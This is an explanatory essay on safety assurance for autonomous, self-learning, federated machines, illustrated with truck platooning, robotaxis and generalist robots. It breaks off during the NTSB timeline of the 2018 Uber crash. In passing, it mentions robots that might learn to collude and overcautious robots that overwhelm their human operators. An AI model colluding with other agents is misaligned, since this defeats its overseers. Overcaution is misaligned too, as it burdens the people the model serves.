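# Assuring federations of autonomous machines that learn and reorganise themselves

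## What assurance is and what embedded software engineering assumes

An embedded system is a computer built into a machine to control a fixed task in a specified setting. Examples include the unit that times fuel injection in a car engine, the electronics in a pacemaker and the autopilot of an airliner. A modern car may contain as many as 150 embedded systems. Because these computers act on physical things, a mistake in their software can injure or kill people. Engineers have spent decades working out how to show, before a machine enters service, that it will cause such harm only extremely rarely. They call this work assurance.

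Some machines now in development fit that description badly. Automated lorries, robots and medical devices are beginning to learn in use, to act with no human ready to take over, and to cooperate with machines from other makers. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, a paper from the Bavarian research institute fortiss, Rueß (2022) called such machines embodied systems and argued that the established methods cannot cover them and that they need a different kind of engineering. His argument concerns federations in particular. In a federation, machines with independent owners or purposes cooperate on a task, and the membership can change. Whether he is right depends a good deal on what the established methods assume.

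### A convoy on a motorway

Suppose that several automated lorries from different makers are heading the same way on a motorway. They find one another by radio, close up, drive on as a group with only a short gap between each lorry and the next, and part again when their routes diverge. Engineers call this platooning. The nearest thing to it in practice came from ENSEMBLE, a project that the European Union co-funded. In September 2021, according to TNO's *Safer European roads thanks to breakthrough in truck platooning* (2021), lorries from seven manufacturers drove in one coordinated platoon for the first time, at a demonstration in Barcelona. (TNO, a Dutch research organisation, led the project.)

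ENSEMBLE's *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (2022) describes the few things a convoy of this kind does. A lorry joins from behind and settles into steady driving. It widens the gap when a car cuts in, follows the others through stop-and-go traffic and brakes with them in an emergency. Eventually it leaves, or the convoy splits. The project defined two versions of the convoy. In the first, every lorry has a driver who remains responsible for the driving, and the gap is about 1.5 seconds, or about 33 metres at 80 km/h. In the second, only the leading lorry has a driver, and the others drive themselves at gaps as short as 0.3 seconds, or about 7 metres. The partners built and demonstrated only the first version. They specified the second on paper, and CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official summary of the project, notes that the second version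 does not fit current European law.

A lorry that is trying to join another may be in radio contact with one vehicle while its radar is tracking a different one. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a check for this. The lorry ahead broadcasts its position and length. The follower's computer uses these to calculate how far away that lorry's tail should be, and compares the result with the distance its own sensors measure to the vehicle in front. If the two agree to within about five metres, the follower joins. If another vehicle is in the next lane at nearly the same distance, the procedure waits.

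The makers agreed on the messages and the joining procedure, but each kept its own brakes, sensors and speed control. So no maker can see the internal design of another's lorry, although the safe following distance depends on how hard both lorries can brake.

### The vocabulary

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines most of the terms, which come from the engineering of dependable systems. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified behaviour or from what people implicitly expect of it. A fault is the cause of a failure, such as a broken part or a design mistake, and an error is the incorrect internal state between the two. A programmer's mistake (fault) might leave a lorry's computer with the wrong distance to the vehicle ahead (error), so that the lorry brakes too late (failure). If another component catches the wrong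 distance in time, there is no failure, and engineers call the design fault-tolerant.

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. It need not involve a broken component. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent accidents were system failures, in which parts that each met their requirements interacted in ways nobody had foreseen.

Assurance, more exactly, is the process of justifying confidence that a system will cause harm no more often than a stated bound. The bound matters. A team that halves the error rate of a component has done something useful, but it has not yet assured anything; for that it must give good reasons to believe that failures will stay below a particular frequency. (Risk is severity times frequency. The severity of a lorry collision is more or less given, so the bound has to fall on the frequency.)

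Validation and verification both contribute to this confidence. In validation, engineers check that the requirements are right, meaning that a system that met them all would be safe in its real surroundings. In verification, they check that the system meets those requirements. Verification can in principle be perfect because it compares one precise description with another, but validation can't be, because it compares a description with the world. The relevant part of the world is the operating domain, which is the set of conditions, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day, in which a machine is designed and permitted to work.

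Engineers set out the result in an assurance case, which consists, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), of claims that an argument justifies on the basis of evidence. When the claims concern safety, the usual name is safety case. A much simplified one for the convoy might run:

- Claim: if the convoy software brakes a lorry for no reason, the car behind will almost never run into it.
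- Argument: the brakes cannot deliver more than gentle braking at the software's request, and nearly all drivers can react to gentle braking in time.
- Evidence: tests in which the software demands hard braking and the brakes do not deliver it, and measurements of drivers' reaction times.

A real case has many layers, with each claim supported by narrower claims until the argument reaches evidence. But even three lines show that the lorry's safety depends partly on whether a stranger in a car is paying attention.

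### The classical process

The work starts with hazard analysis, usually before any software exists. Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022), in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, analysed the ENSEMBLE convoy using guide words such as no, more, less, unintended, early and late. Analysts apply each word to each function and ask what would follow. For braking, "no" means that the lorry fails to brake, and "unintended" means that it brakes without cause. The team then placed each malfunction in various driving situations and rated the combinations on the three scales of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Severity measures how badly people could be hurt, exposure how often the situation arises, and controllability how many drivers could still avoid the harm. Together, the ratings determine whether the combination is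 safety-relevant and, if so, its safety integrity level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements.

Guide words help people search for hazards systematically, but they do not guarantee a complete list. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that hazard analysis is not an exact science and that it depends on skill and experience with similar systems. When a machine does something new, engineers may lack that experience and rely on prototypes and simulation instead.

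As designers identify hazards, they change the design to remove or reduce them. For example, the convoy partners first planned a gap of 0.8 seconds, with the driver as the backup if the automation failed. According to Mascalchi and colleagues, a preliminary safety analysis found that drivers would grow used to the automation, and that their average reaction time might then exceed two seconds. A driver that slow would react too late to prevent a collision, so the partners abandoned the plan. They set a minimum gap of 1.4 seconds and limited the braking that the convoy software can command to 3.5 metres per second squared. Such changes can introduce new hazards (a fire suppression system can itself fail), so the designers repeat the analysis.

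These rounds produce a set of requirements, which state what the system must bring about in its surroundings but not how. One example is that a lorry shall stay at least 1.4 seconds behind the one ahead. The rounds also produce assumptions about those surroundings. One assumption in the convoy analysis was that every lorry can brake at 5 metres per second squared or more, the legal minimum in a brake inspection. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such assumptions are often the most difficult and error-prone part of the whole process. At this point engineers must validate the requirements, which means showing that they would keep people safe if the assumptions hold.

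The specification defines the system's behaviour. The architecture divides the system into components and limits how each can affect the others, so that a fault in one does not spread and only a few, preferably simple, components need the highest assurance. In the convoy, the braking system enforces the 3.5 limit, so it does not carry out an emergency stop that the convoy software commands by mistake. For this hazard, the braking system therefore needs the strictest rating, and the newer, more complicated convoy software does not.

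Programmers and hardware engineers then implement the design, often discovering further hazards that send everyone back to the requirements. After that, Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three checks:

- Intent: the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. If the lorry brakes whenever the specification tells it to, does it really keep its 1.4 seconds?
- Correctness: the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification. Does the code do what the specification describes?
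- Innocuity: whatever is in the implementation without having come from the requirements does no unacceptable harm. A programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions may install a whole mathematical library, and someone must show that the rest of it is harmless.

Intent and correctness hold only under the stated assumptions about the environment. If those assumptions are wrong, a system can pass every check and still be dangerous.

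### Why engineers look inside

Testing a machine for long enough may be sufficient for everyday risks, but a catastrophic failure in an airliner must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and nobody can run a test of anything like that length. In the classical approach, confidence therefore comes mainly from understanding the design. Engineers study how the system works and how it was made until they have good grounds for thinking that it contains few faults or none. From a low likelihood of faults they can infer a low probability of failure. They still test the system to look for faults that the analysis missed and to check its assumptions, but the amount of testing becomes feasible because it is no longer the only evidence. Understanding the design also gives them a reason, which passed tests alone do not, to expect the system to behave in untested cases as it did in tested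 ones.

Aviation has taken this furthest. DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, has five levels of rigour, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, down to E. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at level A, developers must trace every system requirement through more detailed requirements to source code and tests, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it counts against certification even if it works correctly. These rules make developers document intent, correctness and innocuity.

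*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby list the crashes involving MCAS, the flight-control function that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX, as system failures. Both statements can be true, because software can meet its requirements even when those requirements are wrong. The record is good evidence that the industry knows how to verify software, but much weaker evidence about validation. A machine in unfamiliar surroundings is most at risk from failures of validation.

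### Four assumptions

According to Rueß, standards such as DO-178C and ISO 26262 assume that the system behaves deterministically, that its operating environment is clearly defined, that a human operator is always available as a fallback, and that the system does not learn or evolve after deployment. He lists these four assumptions without deriving them from the clauses of either standard, but the process just described relies on each of them.

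Determinism means that the same input, in the same state, produces the same output. Test results therefore remain useful, because if the lorry's software braked correctly in a given situation on Monday, it will do so in that situation on Friday. Determinism also makes traceability useful, since an engineer who traces a requirement to a line of code wants to know what the machine will do, not just what it will usually do. The assumption applies to the software's logic. Hardware wears out at random, and the classical process has always handled that separately, through spare components and other forms of fault tolerance.

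A defined operating domain makes the hazard analysis finite. Analysts can work through the situations that arise on motorways in moderate weather, but not every possible situation. The ENSEMBLE demonstration excluded steep gradients and extreme weather for this reason. The validated requirements are adequate only for the conditions analysed. Test engineers also need a defined domain, because test situations can be a representative sample only of a specified range of conditions.

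Embedded software engineering relies on a human to handle situations the analysis does not cover. Rueß gives the example of an airliner's autopilot, which hands control back to the pilots when it meets something beyond its design. ISO 26262 includes the driver in its ratings under controllability, and places lower demands on the equipment when more drivers could avoid the harm. For a malfunction that could kill, in a situation that arises on almost every drive, the standard assigns level D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm, level C if at least 90% could, and level B if at least 99% could.

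The convoy shows how much safety can depend on a driver. For the version with drivers, Pezzano and colleagues examined 43 combinations of malfunction and situation and found only two that were safety-critical, which led to a single safety goal at level B. For the version with driverless followers, they examined 208 combinations and arrived at 16 safety goals, ten of them at level D. The comparison is imperfect because the driverless followers also steer themselves and drive much closer together, and because the analysis of the version with drivers assumed expert test drivers who would stay alert through a demonstration of about three hours. Still, drivers clearly provide much of the safety in the first design, and the equipment has to provide it in the second. In the version with drivers, the driver also judges whether the lorry is still inside its operating domain, so two of Rueß's assumptions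 depend on the same person.

The ban on learning after deployment keeps the evidence applicable to the machine. Every test, trace and review concerns a particular version of the software, and certification, as Rueß describes it, requires engineers to specify and verify the system's behaviour and intended context in full before the system enters service. If engineers change the software later, they must establish which of the old evidence still applies and replace the rest. Rueß notes that changing one line of safety-critical code in aerospace has reportedly cost more than a million dollars in some cases.

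Embedded software engineering arguably makes a fifth assumption, that somebody is responsible for drawing the boundary of the system, analysing the hazards of the whole and deciding which component must meet which requirement. Rueß doesn't include this in his list of four, but it appears elsewhere in his paper, where he contrasts the centralised architecture of embedded systems with the federated architecture of embodied ones. For an aircraft, the manufacturer does this work. For the ENSEMBLE convoy, a consortium did it, and its members needed more than three years to agree on common specifications, build them into their own lorries and get seven lorries driving together.

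## The argument for a new engineering of embodied systems

The manufacturers in ENSEMBLE agreed beforehand on how their lorries would cooperate. Rueß is concerned with machines that would work out how to cooperate while on the road, with partners their manufacturers had never heard of.

### What counts as an embodied system

Rueß defines embodied systems as decentralised, changing federations of actors that learn, organise themselves and work together on complex tasks in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. An actor is a single self-sufficient machine or program, although he uses "system" and "actor" almost interchangeably. He gives these systems five characteristics, which a more ambitious lorry convoy can illustrate:

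- Cognitive: they build a picture of their situation from sensor data and use it to plan. A lorry would work out that the van ahead is about to change lanes, as well as measuring the distance to it.
- Intent-driven: people state the outcome they want and leave the means open. A customer wants a load in Lyon by six, and the lorry decides whether joining a convoy would help.
- Federated: actors that answer to different people exchange information, negotiate a plan and achieve together what none could achieve alone.
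- Autonomous: their own knowledge, beliefs and preferences increasingly determine what they do. When a plan fails they look for another way and don't simply hand the problem to a person.
- Self-learning: they improve in use, through experience and deliberate exploration. A lorry might learn how a particular trailer behaves on wet roads.

In the classical process, engineers analyse requirements and remove the conflicts between them before anyone writes code. Intents arrive and change while the machine is working, so the machine has to resolve conflicts between them itself. Rueß also sees very little chance that people can ever state their objectives completely and correctly.

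He calls autopilots, parking assistants and factory robots functional automated systems. Engineers plan these systems' tasks in advance for a precisely specified setting. The systems do not learn in operation, they share information with other machines but do not negotiate, and they rely on a person when something unforeseen happens. By these criteria, the convoy ENSEMBLE demonstrated was also an automated system.

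Sifakis and Harel (2022) make a similar distinction in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. They define autonomy as an agent's ability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in its environment. Such an agent must perceive its surroundings, build a model of them, choose among goals, plan, and manage what it knows, none of which a thermostat or a lift needs to do.

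A cyber-physical system joins computers so tightly to the physical objects they control that engineers must describe it with both continuous quantities, such as speed, and the discrete states of software. The term applies however little the system decides for itself, so it includes an anti-lock brake. Rueß calls embodied systems autonomous, self-learning cyber-physical systems, which is a little odd, because one of his main examples is an office assistant that books trips and does taxes. He seems to use "embodied" mainly to mean that a system acts in a physical or social setting where its actions have real consequences.

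Roboticists use "embodied AI" more narrowly. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, reserve the term for agents whose learned intelligence works through a closed loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting in an environment. Their definition can include a simulated robot but excludes a preprogrammed welding robot. It also includes a household robot that works alone and never changes after training, although such a robot lacks two of the five characteristics on Rueß's list.

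### Six contrasts and an argument

Rueß contrasts embedded and embodied systems in six respects:

| | Embedded systems | Embodied systems |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One central design | A federation of separate actors |
| Behaviour | Deterministic | Largely unpredictable |
| Context | Known in advance | Partly unknown |
| Maintenance | Engineers install new versions | The system learns by itself |
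| Requirement | To be dependable | To be worthy of trust |
| Human control | Present | Shrinking |

The rows on behaviour, context, maintenance and human control match the four assumptions that Rueß finds in the established standards. The row on architecture matches an assumption he does not list, that somebody is responsible for the whole system. The row on requirements adds to what engineers have to show, because a trustworthy system, as defined by the European Commission expert group that Rueß follows, must be lawful and ethical as well as robust.

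He does not set out his argument formally, but it seems to run as follows:

1. Machines with these characteristics are coming into use.
2. Current methods of assurance rest on the four assumptions (determinism, a defined domain, a human fallback and no learning after deployment).
3. Embodied systems break all four.
4. Nobody can restore the assumptions without giving up what the machines are for.
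5. So assurance must move from design time into operation.

Rueß asserts the first three outright. He never states that the assumptions cannot be restored, but the argument depends on this, because if makers could easily restore them, they would have no reason to change their methods.

Rueß derives a programme of research from the characteristics of embodied systems. Learned components must become robust, so that a small change in the input does not produce a large change in behaviour, and human-centred, so that people can understand and direct them. Designers need architectures that combine learning with explicit reasoning, and ways to measure how uncertain a machine is. Machines must integrate themselves safely into larger systems. Testing, mathematical proof, runtime monitoring and the assurance case must all cope with components that keep changing. Rueß wants to replace the old sequence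 of design, construction, commissioning and decommissioning with a continuum in which design and verification go on for as long as the system operates. He thinks embodied systems could conceivably do some of this engineering themselves eventually, including managing their own risks.

### Are such machines here?

In 2022 Rueß wrote that most systems in use were merely automated, and that learning during operation was impossible for safety-related applications. Since then, robotaxis have become an ordinary business in parts of the United States. Alphabet's Waymo had about 4,000 of them in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). In September it opened its service to the public in three more cities, bringing the total to 14 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In California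 alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 rides that month with no driver on board, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

These cars are autonomous and have at least some of the cognitive abilities on the list. But they are not a federation, since one company runs them all and is responsible for them. Whether they learn in use depends on whether we count the car or the fleet as the learner. In the architecture that Feng and colleagues describe for connected vehicles, the fleet sends its data to the cloud, where the operator keeps the models, and receives new software over the air. Under that arrangement the fleet learns, but each car's software stays fixed between updates.

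Factory robots are far more numerous, with a headline figure of five million in Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). But Rueß uses production robots as an example of merely automated machines. He counts warehouses among the future uses of embodied systems, and imagines mixed fleets of driverless carriers that adapt to unfamiliar floors and tasks. When one operator owns a warehouse, all its robots and the software that routes them, it has a large automated system rather than the self-adapting fleet Rueß imagines.

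The evidence on humanoid robots is harder to interpret. China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, 97% of the world total, according to an industry body cited in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a little over half as many for the same period, so the two figures must cover different things or one of them is wrong. It is also unclear how the robots are used. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) relays the industry's view that the sector has moved past small trials into routine deployment, while Liao describes manufacturers putting robots to work on trial factory lines. Even an accurate shipment figure would not show how much a robot decides for itself.

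None of this points to a machine with all five characteristics in commercial service, which is a problem for the argument. If "embodied system" means a machine with all five, such systems break the assumptions more or less by definition, but it is doubtful that any are in service yet. If two or three are enough, such systems are certainly in service, but each breaks only some of the assumptions, and somebody has to check which.

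### One category or several?

Rueß's own scenarios vary just as much in how autonomous and federated they are. His robotic copilot is highly autonomous but hardly federated. It shares a cockpit with one human pilot, handles the radio and the weather data, and takes control if the cockpit fills with smoke. If damage changes how the aircraft handles, the robot immediately relearns how to fly it. The office assistant learns what its user wants and does it. In the retail scenario, a customer designs a pair of trainers, production sites and carriers bid for the work, and the winners form a supply chain for that order. This supply chain is fully federated, but a person could usually step in before much went wrong.

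These differences greatly affect assurance. Nobody can pause a flight, and a catastrophic failure must be extraordinarily rare. If an office assistant gives a task to the wrong employee, someone can correct it the next morning. For the supply chain, Rueß asks whether the goods will arrive on time, whether the federation obeys tax law and whether it can show that no child worked on the product. Good records and an auditor would help answer those questions more than a hazard analysis would. Sifakis and Harel exclude personal assistants from their subject, calling autonomous systems very different from them.

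The three scenarios have in common that nobody can write a complete specification before the system starts work. That explains why the classical process is hard to apply to them, but it's a weak basis for a single engineering discipline. "Embodied system" is more useful as a checklist. Each characteristic removes a particular support from an assurance case, so the checklist can be used to identify which supports are missing for a given machine.

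### Deterministic but hard to predict

In the row on behaviour, Rueß contrasts "deterministic" with "largely unpredictable", but these are not opposites. A neural network with fixed parameters will ordinarily return the same output for the same input, so a machine that runs one can fully satisfy the assumption of determinism.

A camera never delivers exactly the same image twice. Rueß points out that for many networks an attacker can change the classification of an image by altering one pixel. An engineer can read conventional code to see which inputs it treats alike, so that one test can stand for many, but nobody can do this with a large network. A lorry that recognised a stationary van on Monday might therefore miss the same van on Friday because the sun is lower. Engineers can no longer infer from tested cases how the system will behave in untested ones, and assurance depended on determinism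 largely because it supported that inference.

The claim that embodied systems break the assumption of determinism is wrong as stated, but something close to it is right. Removing sources of randomness to restore determinism would not help here. Engineers need to know how the network behaves between the cases they have tried or, failing that, when to distrust it.

### Keeping the assumptions

The obvious ways for makers to hold on to the old assumptions are to freeze the software, narrow the operating domain and keep people on call.

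Freezing the network is the simplest option. The maker trains it before release, then leaves it unchanged until enough new data has come in to retrain it in the laboratory. The copilot could then no longer relearn to fly a damaged aircraft, but a fleet would still get most of the benefit of experience, with some delay. The maker must re-examine the evidence with each update. Sifakis and Harel note that changing critical software over the air already departs from standard engineering practice.

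Waymo shows how far a company can get inside a bounded operating domain. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of the area served in each region, which range from about 130 square kilometres in Dallas to more than 900 in Phoenix. The twelve largest fleets on Herger's list together cover at least 3,800 square kilometres, about one and a half times the size of Luxembourg. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October the company was adding almost 650 square kilometres in five places within a week. Rueß wrote that a controller trained on the outskirts of Phoenix would probably fail miserably in Algiers. Waymo's growth is consistent with his claim, since the company opens one bounded area after another, but it suggests that a lot of business fits inside such areas.

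Sifakis and Harel explain that boundaries help because the surroundings inside a known area are much more predictable, fewer kinds of interaction can occur, and the operator can install extra instruments. Driving within such boundaries is level 4 on the scale of driving automation published by the engineering society SAE, and they see a significant gap between it and level 5, driving without restriction. Still, a geofence does little to limit what can happen inside it, so it does not make the hazard analysis complete. Sifakis and Harel cite an analysis that found 176 types of hazard for automated vehicles, most of which presumably exist in Dallas as well.

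A larger fleet will also need more teleoperators, as Stumpf points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, but a remote operator is a weak substitute for a pilot in the cockpit. Sifakis and Harel stress that a person who has to intervene first needs enough information and time to understand the situation. A remote operator can't do anything useful within the 0.3-second gap of ENSEMBLE's driverless followers, so the machine has to make itself safe, and the operator deals with what comes afterwards, such as getting a stranded vehicle moving again. Asking for help more often is only a partial answer, because overcautious robots can overwhelm their operators and add delay, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026).

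For a robotaxi, then, the claim that nobody can restore the assumptions looks mostly false. The maker can keep the software fixed between updates and the domain bounded, and still get passengers where they are going. Only the assumption of a human fallback no longer holds.

The convoy, by contrast, lost much of its benefit, because keeping a driver in every lorry forced the ENSEMBLE partners to accept a much longer gap between lorries. The only known way to restore a body responsible for the whole convoy is a consortium like theirs, which excludes every lorry from a non-member. The claim is most true of systems that people want for their openness. These include open federations and general-purpose household robots, since a robot that can work only in approved kitchens on approved dishes is no longer general-purpose.

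### What newer standards allow

Feng and colleagues divide the history of robot safety into three stages. Functional safety concerns component failures. Physical safety, which arrived with robots that work beside people, concerns contact and sets limits on force and pressure. Behavioural safety concerns hazards that arise from a machine's decisions in an open world it only partly observes, even when every component is working. The later concerns add to the earlier ones, so a robot that makes sensible decisions still needs an emergency stop. Feng and colleagues name UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 as the main documents for behavioural safety and describe this body of standards as still forming.

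Each of these relaxes an assumption of the older standards. ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that road vehicles cause when nothing has failed, such as when glare blinds a camera. It requires developers to search for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, so it does not assume that the original list was complete. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case but leaves the choice of methods largely to the maker, who must keep collecting evidence after launch. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses the use of AI in safety functions, and ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. These last two documents carry less authority than the others.

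The claim that current methods rest on the four assumptions was too sweeping even in 2022. It fits DO-178C and ISO 26262, the two standards Rueß names, but UL 4600 had already dropped the assumption of a human fallback. He does discuss assurance cases as a fundamentally different approach, and thinks they could adapt to changing systems if they were more rigorous and more automated.

The newer standards are still written for a maker who defines the product, states its operating domain and is responsible for the evidence, but a federation that forms on a motorway has no such maker.

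### The case for hybrid design

Sifakis and Harel describe the same shift as Rueß, from small centralised systems in predictable environments to large, distributed, autonomous ones in unpredictable environments, but they explain it differently. In their view, neither of the field's two ways of building machines is good enough. In model-based engineering, people write an explicit model of the system and its surroundings and derive the behaviour from it. This gives strong guarantees but cannot handle the complexity of an open road. In end-to-end learning, a neural network maps sensor data directly to commands. This handles complexity better but is hard to explain and verify.

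They also criticise the V-model, the development process behind ISO 26262, in which engineers break requirements down from the whole system to its parts and then validate from the parts back up. The V-model assumes that someone knows the requirements from the start. They consider this unrealistic even for complex systems without autonomy, because companies rarely design such systems from scratch.

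Sifakis and Harel propose a hybrid in which learned components handle perception and model-based components make decisions. They divide the decisions by time scale. Keeping a safe distance is a short-term goal that control theory handles well, and completing a journey is a long-term goal with room for error. Manoeuvres such as overtaking lie between them and are the hardest, because they are safety-critical and depend on what others will do. Engineers can verify these tasks separately and then prove that the vehicle behaves safely, assuming its perception is correct. They call this relative verification. For overall safety, they would add a trusted monitor that can take over from an untrusted component.

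Elementary probability shows what relative verification achieves:

P(collision) ≤ P(perception is wrong) + P(collision, given that perception is right)

Verification can make the last term very small. The bound on collisions then depends almost entirely on how often perception makes errors that matter, which nobody can verify. Sifakis and Harel mention a car whose autopilot reportedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Even a perfectly verified planner would have slowed down in response to that error. They acknowledge that a learned component could be "correct" only in a probabilistic sense, and they doubt that people will trust autonomous systems as much as they trust airliners. They advise limiting the ambition for full autonomy and dividing the work sensibly between people and machines.

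They have less to offer for federations. They class platooning among self-organising architectures, in which the members, their positions and their roles all change, and they conclude that formally verifying the whole is not feasible. Safe parts also do not guarantee a safe whole. For example, four cars that arrive together at a four-way stop and strictly obey the right-of-way rule will wait for one another indefinitely. This leaves simulation and testing, and they want better foundations for these too, because a million simulated miles prove little until someone can explain how they relate to real ones.

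The disagreement with Rueß is therefore smaller than it first appears, since he also wants to mix model-based and data-driven methods. It is about whether a machine's decisions can stay in a form that engineers can model. If they can, engineers can keep much of the classical process for the part of the machine that makes decisions. That seems achievable for a lorry on a motorway, which has a limited repertoire of manoeuvres, but the trend is less encouraging for general-purpose robots. Sinha and colleagues describe models that go from images and instructions to actions, and whose internal divisions, once specified by designers, now emerge from training. Other robots have a separate planner and controller, but a mismatch between the two can produce dangerous behaviour that neither would produce alone.

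### The problem as roboticists state it in 2026

Sinha and colleagues write about generalist robots, which use cameras and other sensors to carry out instructions given in ordinary language. The same robot might cook, fold laundry and repair a car. They explain that robot safety has traditionally meant keeping x(t), the physical state of the robot and its surroundings at time t, outside a set U of unsafe states at all times. This formulation is concise and general, and has supported decades of mathematical results on avoiding collisions and limiting forces.

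But the geometry of a kitchen doesn't show that an uncut blueberry is dangerous to a one-year-old, or that a blanket shouldn't lie on a space heater. A person who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach with ammonia, but won't think to say so. Sinha and colleagues call this semantic safety. They consider it infeasible to list all the constraints, so nobody can write down U. Even when a robot has understood what is wanted, its actions may not match its plan. They also warn that people may deliberately misuse or attack robots.

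Hazard analysis starts from a list of what a system does. The guide words in the ENSEMBLE analysis worked because the analysts had a list of functions to apply them to, but a machine that does whatever people ask of it has no such list. Its operating domain is also harder to define. Engineers would like to detect when a robot has left the conditions it trained for, but Sinha and colleagues ask what it could mean to be outside the training data when that data is the internet.

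Their account supports much of what Rueß wrote about uncertain contexts, and they too want evaluation to continue after release, which they say is standard in autonomous driving. They barely discuss federations, and they mention groups of robots mainly as a danger, because robots might learn to collude.

### How much can move into operation?

Rueß concludes at one point that assurance increasingly needs evidence from runtime "instead of" assurance through the design process. Elsewhere he makes the weaker case for continuous assurance, which engineers provide provisionally at design time and the system then monitors and updates in operation.

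The stronger version goes beyond what his premises support. Somebody has to decide whether to deploy a machine before it has any operating record. For very rare and very serious failures, waiting for operational evidence would mean waiting for accidents. A monitor can stop a robot from handing a blueberry to an infant only if a person or a machine has already identified the danger, so designing the monitor raises the validation problem again. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the safeguards of a generalist robot will need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's own abilities. They place a great deal of the work before deployment, in the choice of training data, the architecture, the training itself and the hardware.

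The weaker version is much more plausible, and federations provide the best reason for it, because some of the relevant facts do not exist at design time. The ENSEMBLE analysts had to assume a minimum braking ability for every lorry because they could not know which one would be in front, what it would be carrying or how worn its brakes would be. A lorry that has just joined a convoy could obtain at least some of this information and widen the gap if necessary. To do so, it would need an accurate model of its situation and an estimate of how reliable that model is.

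## What a situationally aware machine knows

A lorry that controls its own distance from the lorry ahead has to work out what is around it, what condition its brakes and sensors are in, and what nearby drivers and machines are about to do. The usual name for this is situational awareness.

### From pilots to machines

The idea comes from research on people. According to IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineering society, it emerged mainly from investigations of aviation accidents. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, gave it its standard form: an operator perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean and projects what they will do next. She named attention and working memory as critical limits. (A pilot who is staring at one instrument is not reading the others.)

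Rueß asks for much the same of a machine, under the names perception, interpretation and imagination. Imagination, in his usage, covers reasoning, planning and projection into the future. He wants the machine to apply these abilities to a model of its surroundings and a model of itself, and to recognise the goals and plans of other actors. For a lorry doing 80 km/h on a motorway, that might mean:

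| | Surroundings | The lorry itself | Others' intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Something is 60 metres ahead | The brakes are very hot | The van on the left is drifting towards the line |
| Interpret | It is a stationary car | They are weaker than usual | Its driver wants to change lanes |
| Project | The lorry will reach it in under three seconds | Stopping will take longer | The van will soon be in front |

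Intentions are the hardest of these because no sensor measures them. But machines in a federation can share theirs. A lorry in a convoy, for example, can announce its next manoeuvre by radio. In research on language models, "situational awareness" instead means a model's knowledge about itself, such as whether somebody is testing it.

### What is where, and how it behaves

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a machine's model of the world in another way, into a local model and a domain model. The local model describes the machine's current surroundings, including the road layout, the signs, and the positions and apparent intentions of other road users. The domain model describes how such things behave, including the physics of braking and people's reaction times. The machine uses the domain model to predict how the local model will change, and picks an action based on that prediction.

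The domain model is much easier to assure than the local model. Engineers can write a domain model by hand, check it against physics and use it to build a component that vetoes dangerous actions. The local model of a car or lorry usually comes from neural networks, and a machine on the road has no independent information about the world to compare it with. If the local model leaves out a pedestrian, even a perfectly verified planner will calculate that the lane is free, and a safety check that uses the same model will pass the plan.

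There are exceptions. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace needs only its own position, which a conventional navigation system supplies. The ENSEMBLE lorries could check one entry in the local model, the distance to the lorry ahead, against that lorry's broadcasts.

### The Uber collision, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 71 km/h, with a human operator at the wheel as backup. It carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her and where it had expected her to go:

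| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later ones) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
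| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

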